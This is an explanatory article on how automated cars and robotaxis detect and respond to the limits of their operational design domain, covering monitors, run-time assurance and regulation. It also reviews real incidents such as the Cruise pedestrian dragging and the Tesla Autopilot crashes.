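| Situation | Unlike the training data | Outside the ODD | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A house painted bright pink | Yes | No | No |
| A quiet street just beyond the map | No | Yes | Usually not |
| A cloudburst like those recorded by test drivers | No | Yes | Yes |
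| A child running out between parked cars | No | No | Yes |
| A road worker in unfamiliar clothes directing traffic | Yes | No | Yes |

An out-of-distribution detector would flag the pink house and the road worker, but not the child or the cloudburst, which are both in the training data.

Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers treat "unsafe" and "out of distribution" as the same thing. They describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It ought to work equally well under black ceilings, since the ceiling is irrelevant to the task, but neural networks often become highly uncertain there.

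A model can also fail on familiar inputs. For a traffic-sign detector built for European cars, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in few training images. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data cover well, because the settings with the best overall score happened to work poorly for that sign. Comparing inputs with the training data would not reveal this last failure.

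### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measures how much the three sets overlap. The task was to find the runway in a picture taken during landing. The team started with 12,212 synthetic training images and kept only the 64% that met the ODD they had written. They trained a small object detector on images of 22 runways, used 5 more runways for validation, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The detector failed on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard that counted an error if it missed the runway or drew a box that matched it poorly.

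The team then placed three monitors in series. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with six permitted ranges, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. It could not check the weather because the data did not record it. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with extreme values. The third, which the team calls an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, checked for signs that the model was failing, whether or not the image was unusual. It stored the ranges of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejected any image that produced values outside them.

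In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last column follows from them.

| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
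| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors removed about half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of all images. The errors they removed amounted to 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the error rate was still 17.7%. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better than chance.

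The model handled 78% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected, so being outside the ODD was a poor predictor of failure. This is not quite a fair test of the monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the stated limits even if the model can handle them.

In a second experiment, the team added artificial blur, fog, noise and brightness to the images but left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the difference. Under the heaviest noise, the model failed on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor let through 94% of the errors. Under medium fog, the model still succeeded on 74% of the images, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 79% of them. Under medium "frosted" blur, the model failed on 38.6% of the images, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught only about a sixth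 of these failures, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties.

The team concludes that the monitors complement one another but reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. The team chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so more elaborate ones might do better.

### Why a novel object can look familiar

Li and colleagues argue that the common detectors measure the wrong thing, and they doubt that refinement will be enough. An output score shows whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to assign, and a feature distance shows whether its internal representation is unusual, but neither shows whether the input came from a different source. A classifier of cats and dogs needs only the features that separate cats from dogs, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to have the features typical of one.

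They showed this by training a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then testing it on dogs. The feature-distance detector had an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way. They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When detectors using output scores were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

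To find out how well any feature-based detector could do, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, information no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Real detectors did worse, partly because the features that will matter cannot be known in advance. The features that were best for detecting one collection of novel images made detection of other collections worse.

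The usual ways of detecting novel objects have related weaknesses. Disagreement among models reflects uncertainty about labels, so it shrinks as the training data grow, even though novel objects remain just as likely to appear. Engineers can also add an "other" class and train it on sample outliers, but this works mainly for outliers that resemble the samples. In one test, a network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

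A detector that estimates the probability of each input directly can perform poorly even if its estimates are perfect. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An exact model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score because they are equally rare among familiar inputs, although 2 is far more likely to be novel. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean is a huge negative number, ranks larger values as more suspicious and reaches 0.92. But choosing the better model requires knowing on which side of the familiar inputs the novel ones lie.

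Hodge and colleagues cite more encouraging work with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Given only the names of the outlier classes, it was over 90% accurate at detecting novel images similar to familiar ones. This could be valuable for hazards that someone can name but has no pictures of, though it is less promising for hazards that nobody has thought of.

### When detection cannot be learned

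Detection also has mathematical limits. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In out-of-distribution detection, the training data come only from a familiar distribution D_in, while the test data come from a mixture,

D = (1 − π) D_in + π D_out,

where π is the share of novel inputs and D_out is unknown. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, call detection learnable if one algorithm approaches the best achievable error as the training data grow, for every pair of D_in and D_out in some stated collection.

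Fang and colleagues prove that the detection of novel inputs is not learnable across all possible pairs of familiar and novel input distributions, because the two may overlap. Even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance. Detection is learnable under some other assumptions, for instance when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

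Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that earlier theory made the problem look worse than it is. The earlier definition required one sample size to suffice for every possible world. They also consider a weaker requirement, under which the algorithm must succeed once it has enough data, but the amount needed may differ between worlds. They prove that even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn to tell them apart, which disproves a conjecture by Fang's team. Any finite set of training points fits infinitely many worlds, and a gap between two points may hold familiar inputs in one world and novel ones in another.

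But detection becomes learnable if every novel input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then reject any input that is more than τ from all its training examples. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the data accumulate. In practice τ is hard to know, because engineers can measure the distance to the novel objects they have collected, but not to a hazard they have never come across.

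Letting the detector adjust itself during operation creates another problem. Suppose it resets its threshold as conditions drift, so as to keep false alarms at a rate α. If high scores become more common, the cause may be a harmless change in familiar inputs, or a share π of truly novel inputs whose scores look like the high end of the familiar range. Without labels the two cases produce identical data, so the detector must set the same threshold in both. According to *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), this puts a ceiling on the detection that any such method can guarantee:

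κ = α / (π + α(1 − π)).

If α and π are both 5%, the ceiling is about 51%. This is a worst case, and the detector may catch more when novel inputs have more distinctive scores.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A proof would require the system to detect exactly when a situation falls outside its knowledge. Its internal representation would have to separate everything unknown from everything known, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it does. He regards uncertainty within familiar data as a solved problem, and recommends large pre-trained vision models as a practical way to improve novelty detection.

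The theorems partly support Dietterich, since each positive result depends on an assumption about unobserved inputs. But his argument rules out only unconditional proof. Engineers can still prove safety under stated assumptions, and he suggests describing the field's aim this way and measuring progress by how much the assumptions shrink.

### Monitoring the danger instead

The main reply to these difficulties is that a system may not need to recognise that a situation is new if it can recognise that it is dangerous. A car doesn't have to identify an object in the road to stop before hitting it.

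One way for a system to recognise an unforeseen situation is to estimate, during operation, how likely its perception is to fail. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) develops such an estimate for automated valet parking. It starts from the hazard of a collision with a pedestrian and traces the possible causes back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun. A Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the model. The network then uses live sensor readings to estimate how reliable the object detector currently is, and how uncertain that estimate is.

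The network contains only the conditions that the hazard analysis identified, so a hazard the analysis missed would not change the estimate. Learning the limits from simulation can also give strange results. Under two of the published rules, a car travelling above 56.64 km/h in very heavy rain (more than 1.84 centimetres an hour) is within its limits if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside them if it is higher. If that value is visibility in metres, as the paper's definitions indicate, the rules permit driving in thicker fog but forbid it in thinner fog.

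Run-time assurance can keep a vehicle within a safety envelope without a list of everything that might cause it to leave. A complex controller, often a learned one, normally operates the vehicle, while a simple checker, which engineers can verify, tests the controller's proposed actions. If an action would take the vehicle out of the envelope, a simple backup controller takes over. This design is called the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that its purpose is to restrict the learned controller's authority without having to verify that controller.

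Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define the envelope for an emergency brake as a set S of known safe states. The requirement is

EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that braking from any state in the envelope leads only to states that are also in it. For a stationary obstacle, the envelope can consist of all combinations of speed and clear distance that leave room to stop. If the robotaxi takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 25 metres to stop from 30 mph. With 40 metres clear it is inside the envelope, and with 20 it is outside. The checker therefore has to reject any action that would reduce the clear distance below 25 metres at that speed. The calculation is the same for a worker in yellow as for a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry.

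The checker must still detect that something is there. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a system that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and a conventional algorithm in place of a neural network. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. At 25 metres the guarantee then covers objects at least 35 centimetres high. To be sure of stopping for a 30-centimetre object, which the lidar is certain to detect only from 20 metres, the robotaxi would have to slow to about 26 mph.

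This earlier system checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues make it less disruptive by letting the learned controller try again. When the controller proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint and the controller proposes a new action. The backup takes over only if that action also fails the check. Their proof assumes that the checker never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action is always available, and that the safety software operates within its own stated limits.

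If a checker is imperfect, letting the controller try again raises the risk that an unsafe action is approved. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the controller is not malicious. In the paper's solution, the checker works out the whole set of permitted actions in advance and limits the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. This guarantee holds whichever controller proposes the actions.

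They also prove a limit on what any checker can do with incomplete information. Suppose two situations look similar to the sensors but require different decisions. Let α be the risk of approving something unsafe, β the rate at which the checker fails to permit what is safe, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the observations distinguish the two situations. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If deep and shallow floodwater look identical to the car, δ is 0. A checker that approves driving into deep water at most 1% of the time must then refuse shallow water at least 99% of the time. A better algorithm cannot lower this minimum, but a depth sensor could. If the sensor raised δ to 0.6, the minimum would fall to 39%.

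### What the envelope takes for granted

The envelope also depends on assumptions about the world, and Rueß and Burton list uncertainty about the envelope itself as a problem of open environments. The 25-metre stopping distance assumes good grip on the road. If the car could slow by only 1 metre per second every second on ice, it would need about 97 metres. Engineers can monitor grip because they know it matters, but an assumption that nobody wrote down may also fail. For example, the lidar guarantee covers only objects with height, so a checker that relies on it alone could approve driving into a trench across the road.

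An envelope also protects only against the harms in its definition. One based on stopping distance may prevent the robotaxi from hitting the worker in yellow, but it does not make the car obey the worker's hand signals or recognise what emergency tape means. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters concentrate on collisions, the drivable area and local manoeuvres. It proposes also checking wider consequences, such as whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted area, but someone must first tell the system which areas are restricted.

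Although designers cannot list every object that might end up on a road, they still have a much better chance of listing the physical assumptions behind a stopping distance, and they can test each one. Run-time assurance is therefore a strong defence against collisions with unforeseen objects, but a weak one against hazards that depend on what something means.

Novelty detectors can still help if the response to an alarm causes little disruption. If an unfamiliar scene made the robotaxi slow from 30 to 20 mph, its stopping distance would fall from about 25 metres to 12. With the illustrative lidar figures, the smallest obstacle it would be certain to stop for would shrink from 35 centimetres to 22. A false alarm would delay the passengers by a few seconds.

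## What should a system do at or beyond its limits?

An automated car near its limits can refuse to set out, slow down, take another route, ask a person to take over, pull off the road or stop in its lane. The later it acts, the fewer of these options remain, and the more likely the remaining ones are to create a danger of their own.

### Refusing, rerouting and slowing down

Refusing to start a trip carries very little risk because the car is already parked. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a check before activation for cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The system may switch on only if the driver is belted in and available, a self-check finds no fault, the data recorder works, and the weather and road are suitable. The road must also exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. A robotaxi needs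 similar checks, except those on the driver, and it has to consider the whole trip. If it sets off in drizzle with a storm forecast, it starts inside its ODD but may be outside it twenty minutes later.

Rerouting works for limits tied to a place, such as a closed street or the edge of the map, but it helps little when heavy rain covers the whole city.

Slowing down can keep a car inside its limits or bring it back. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car that is following another at a safe distance when rain starts. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the car behind needs a gap of at least

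d = vt + v²/2b − u²/2f,

where v is its own speed, t its reaction time and b the braking it can rely on, while u and f are the speed and braking of the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph and the robotaxi takes half a second to react. On a dry road, with b at 5 metres per second squared and f at 8, it needs about 13 metres. On a wet road, with b at 3.5 and f at 6, it needs more than 17.

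A gap of 14 metres was therefore safe before the rain and is too short afterwards. Slowing by 2 mph would make it long enough again, but the car is breaking its own safety rule for the second or so that this takes. Fraunhofer's researchers propose two thresholds for deciding whether the car may carry on. One concerns whether it could still brake in time if the car in front made an emergency stop now, and the other how long it will take to restore a safe gap. A car that fails these tests should make a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the actions that bring it to a minimal risk condition.

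### When a fault shrinks the domain

A fault that reduces what a car can do can put it outside its ODD even if nothing around it has changed. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell (2018) proposed that the car store a version of its ODD in software and restrict it according to which functions still work, and built a proof of concept on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo. Brettin and colleagues give an example from related work by Colwell, in which a sensor failure shortens the distance at which the car can detect objects. The car may keep driving, but only in the part of its ODD where the shorter range is enough.

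Suppose the robotaxi's main lidar fails and its remaining sensors can reliably detect obstacles only within 15 metres. With the same reaction time and dry-road braking as before, it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) or less. Its restricted ODD therefore has a 22 mph limit, and a car travelling at 30 mph when the lidar fails is immediately outside it. On quiet streets the car could slow down and finish the trip, but on a road where traffic is much faster, it would do better to leave at the next turning.

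Some faults restrict a car's movement in only one direction. A car whose sensors no longer cover the area behind it on the right may be able to continue in its lane but not to cross to the hard shoulder. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, therefore check sensor coverage region by region as well as overall. They also point out that a car that must keep driving after a fault may need different hardware from one that only has to stop safely. In their case study of an invented vehicle, simply removing components offered little scope for savings once safety was a fixed requirement, while merging or relocating functions offered more.

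Restricting the ODD also depends on diagnosing the fault. If dirt on a lens halves the detection range and the car does not diagnose this, it keeps operating under its old limits.

### Asking a driver to take over

If a car cannot stay within its limits by itself, it may be able to prompt a human to take over. UN Regulation 157 sets fixed times for the takeover sequence. The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to the UN treaty record. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h.

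| Time after the request begins | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning, with sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded, and turns on the hazard lights |
| Until the car stops | Aims to slow by no more than 4 metres per second squared |

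During the first ten seconds the car may slow down, but it must not stop unless it has to, for instance because something is blocking the road. After a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre at once. Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the regulation allows only when a collision is imminent. An emergency manoeuvre may use full braking force, and the system continues to operate afterwards.

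At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore issue its takeover request at least 524 metres before its ODD ends. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres.

The system must also check that a driver is available to take over. It requires at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or head movements. Without them it gives a warning, and if the warning has no effect, it must request a takeover within 15 seconds. If a driver fainted just after giving those signs, the car could continue for 55 seconds before it began to brake, even if it started the manoeuvre as early as the normal sequence allows.

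The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. If the car cannot reach a safer place, it stops in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the car must not move again without input from a person.

### Foreseen, sudden and unnoticed exits

UN Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, such as the end of the motorway, from unplanned ones, such as bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before it gets there if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the event, which may leave too little time to wait for the driver and then stop.

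A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a fog bank 150 metres ahead will reach it in about four seconds. By then, the warning may only just have become stronger, and if nobody takes over, the car will have to drive in the fog for at least another six seconds. The fallback therefore has to work in a wider range of conditions than normal driving, and testing it only inside the ODD leaves out the conditions where the car may need it most.

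A car may also leave its ODD without detecting the exit. Brettin and colleagues consider a case in which an automated system outside its ODD can still drive but can no longer make a minimal risk manoeuvre. Black ice could have this effect on a robotaxi whose monitor does not check for it. The car follows its lane normally at a steady speed, and the problem appears only when it has to brake. Brettin and colleagues write that the manoeuvre's success could then be a matter of luck.

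A system operating near a limit can cross it back and forth many times. Brettin and colleagues give the examples of connection delay hovering around a limit of 250 milliseconds and humidity hovering around a limit of 90%. They leave the problem to future work and suggest that control engineering may help.

One standard technique from that field is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for leaving and returning. Suppose the robotaxi's rain limit is 7.6 millimetres an hour and successive readings are 7.5, 7.7, 7.4, 7.8 and 7.5. With a single threshold, the car changes its status four times. If it may return only when the reading falls below 6, it changes once and stays outside. Hysteresis matters most when each change would hand control from the software to a person or back, since every handover takes time and could go wrong. The drawback is that the car sometimes remains out of service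 in rain that its ODD permits.

### The Cruise pedestrian dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from reports that Cruise commissioned.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against the signal. The Cruise car kept accelerating as she crossed its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

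| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The Cruise car's predictions show the Nissan and the pedestrian on conflicting paths, but its software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
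| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which gradually slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

It had dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

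According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision by pulling out of traffic in many cases and staying where they were in others. This car chose the wrong response because it had assessed the collision incorrectly. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of much of the area close to it. A side camera captured the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

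The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so redundant sensors or computers would not necessarily have helped. The car had not recognised a trapped person, but it had detected from wheel slip that it was not moving as it should, which limited the harm. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

After stopping, the car waited only a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. It was already doing so when remote staff connected, within about five seconds of the impact. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car pause for remote help and not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. UN Regulation 157 bans cars from moving again without human input, which would have had a similar effect, but it applies to cars with a driver.

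The failures continued after the car had stopped. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander did so about two minutes after the crash. Cruise initially treated the crash as a minor collision, based on what its remote staff had reported. An outside law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with regulators. They relied on a video to show what had happened, but poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings.

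California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars because, according to its explanation quoted by NHTSA, a car might pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report of the crash.

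Cruise's filing describes this as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. One crash cannot show how often pulling over does harm, and pulling over is probably the right response to many collisions. But it requires an accurate picture of the car's surroundings just when a collision has made that picture least reliable.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

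Staying put can also do harm. Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Some of the cars had stopped because they could not safely handle the situation. A stationary car is unlikely to cause a serious crash, but it may delay a fire engine, and it takes firefighters' attention away from the emergency.

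Of the fire department's 74 reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. None of the incidents definitively harmed anyone. The totals don't include a rate per mile or a comparison with human drivers, who also block fire engines. But the reports show that a car can reach a minimal risk condition as its designers intended and still transfer risk to people outside it.

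Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. If so, an attempt to reduce one danger contributed to another. A single rule, whether "clear the road" or "stay put", will be wrong in some situations. A car that has hit something should wait, while an undamaged one in front of a fire station should move if it detects that the way is clear.

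### One event, many stranded cars

Blocked streets become a much larger problem when many cars stop at once. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that was attributed to a concert elsewhere in the city, which overloaded the mobile network. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many units that would otherwise fail independently. They ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic lights.

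San Francisco had a milder version of that test on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for a reply, which added to the congestion.

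The cars could therefore handle most dark signals, and the weak point was a precaution that had worked when requests were rare. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a remote operator's help for one minute every two hours. On average, between eight and nine operators are busy, so a staff of 12 can usually answer quickly. If a power cut makes 500 cars ask for help at the same moment, the 12 operators need about 42 minutes to answer them all. Any staffing level based on average demand will lead to similar delays when enough cars ask at once.

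Adding staff helps only up to a point, because the same power cut may disable the mobile network. A car needs a rule for dark traffic signals that it can apply without help, and somewhere to wait outside the junction. The operator can also take cars off the road in stages when an outage starts, before they all need assistance. Tests of a single car would miss the problem, since each car might perform well if it were the only one requesting help.

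### What a remote human can do

Remote help comes in two main forms. In remote assistance, a person advises the car, for example by interpreting a confusing sign or marking a route around an obstacle, while the car's software continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox use remote assistance, according to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025).

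Hans and Walter argue that remote assistance can resolve a local problem, but usually only once the car has stopped. The car therefore makes its minimal risk manoeuvre first, perhaps in the middle of a lane, and then gets advice. A remote assistant could guide it past a crashed lorry but not through several miles of road without lane markings. A remote driver could take it along that road, and could also take over while the car was still moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison rests on reasoning about a hypothetical lorry service, not on an experiment.

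The more a remote person can do, the more the car depends on the network. A remote driver needs a stable video link with little delay, and gaps in coverage can break the area of operation into what Hans and Walter call "ODD-Islands". Remote assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay, but it cannot help with a decision the car makes in a fraction of a second, as in the Cruise crash, unless the car is designed to wait.

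Because no operator can guarantee a connection, Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without it. They suggest that a dedicated system, separate from the one that normally drives, perform the manoeuvre. The international standard ISO 23793-1 instead makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system. Under that standard, a car that lost its connection would depend on the same system that had needed remote help.

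A dedicated system for bringing the car to a safe stop would have a smaller task than the main system, since it only has to find a safe place and get there. But it would still have to cope with the roadworks or heavy rain that defeated the main system, and Brettin and colleagues admit that some situations will be too hard for it as well. Their proposal limits how far remote operation can extend the operational design domain. Another approach, which they attribute to earlier researchers, is to keep a clear corridor in front of the remotely driven car so that it can brake safely if the link fails.

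### When stopping is not an option

A car surrounded by a forest fire should keep moving even if smoke has put it far outside its ODD. Brettin and colleagues accept that natural disasters, rescues and war zones might justify remote driving beyond the permitted conditions, but say that these cases need more study. The developer has no evidence of how the car will behave outside its ODD, so any decision must weigh the known danger of stopping against the unknown danger of continuing.

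In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) propose a method for adjusting a system's behaviour when it leaves its ODD. They tested it on a simulated autonomous ship. The method divides the ship's surroundings into a small number of situations, such as "many large vessels nearby, short time to collision". Tests give the probability of moving from each situation to each of the others, or to a failure. During operation, the software updates these probabilities and calculates whether the ship still meets its safety requirements.

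Each situation has a criticality score, which measures how far it falls short of a requirement. If the required chance of success is 0.96 and the model gives 0.85, the score is 0.11. When the ship no longer meets a requirement, the software blocks the situation with the highest score and recalculates. It repeats this until the model meets the requirements or too many situations are blocked.

The team created 20 cases by adding random disturbances to the probabilities. A ship with a fixed controller violated the requirements in all 20, while the adaptive one avoided violations in 14. But the requirements were very lenient, allowing up to a 95% chance that the ship would come close to a catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations. The guarantee also covers only situations that the model's few attributes can describe. The ship responded to critical situations with a crash stop, so the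 method does not yet cover what a vessel should do when it cannot stop.

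## Where have cars on the road gone past their limits?

A car can exceed its limits in several ways, and each needs a different fix. The manufacturer may have set no limit, or may have specified one without making the car enforce it. The car may fail to detect that it has reached a limit, or detect it and respond badly. The designers may also never have thought of the situation. A car can also fail well inside its ODD if the designers were wrong about what it could handle there.

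Most of the public evidence comes from Tesla, whose driver-assistance systems leave a human in charge, and Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver.

### Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic

Autopilot, the older of Tesla's systems, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front while the driver watches the road. Tesla's manual said the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on in many other places.

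In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order changes, found in its 2017 report that drivers could go on misusing such systems unless the systems restricted themselves to the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards that enforce this restriction.

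A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause. Tesla told investigators that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

That is largely right as a reading of SAE International's definitions. The NTSB wanted more than the definitions require because it had investigated crashes in which drivers were left to enforce the operating limits.

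### The 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
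|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering function, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Beta version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded by NHTSA | 377 | 15 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The total of 29 counts fatal crashes, not deaths, and NHTSA excluded more than half of these crashes. It excluded a crash if another vehicle was at fault, if Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or if the evidence was unclear. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

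For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten in 19. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks at the time, so the checks were poor evidence that anyone was supervising the car.

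One of the fatal crashes took place in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash. A Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a lorry turning across its path.

The crashes on slippery roads involve a different limit, which is grip. The cars usually left their lane almost as soon as the steering function lost the centre of it, so a warning at that moment would have come too late for most drivers. To prevent such crashes, a car would have to detect poor grip beforehand and either slow down or keep the steering function from engaging.

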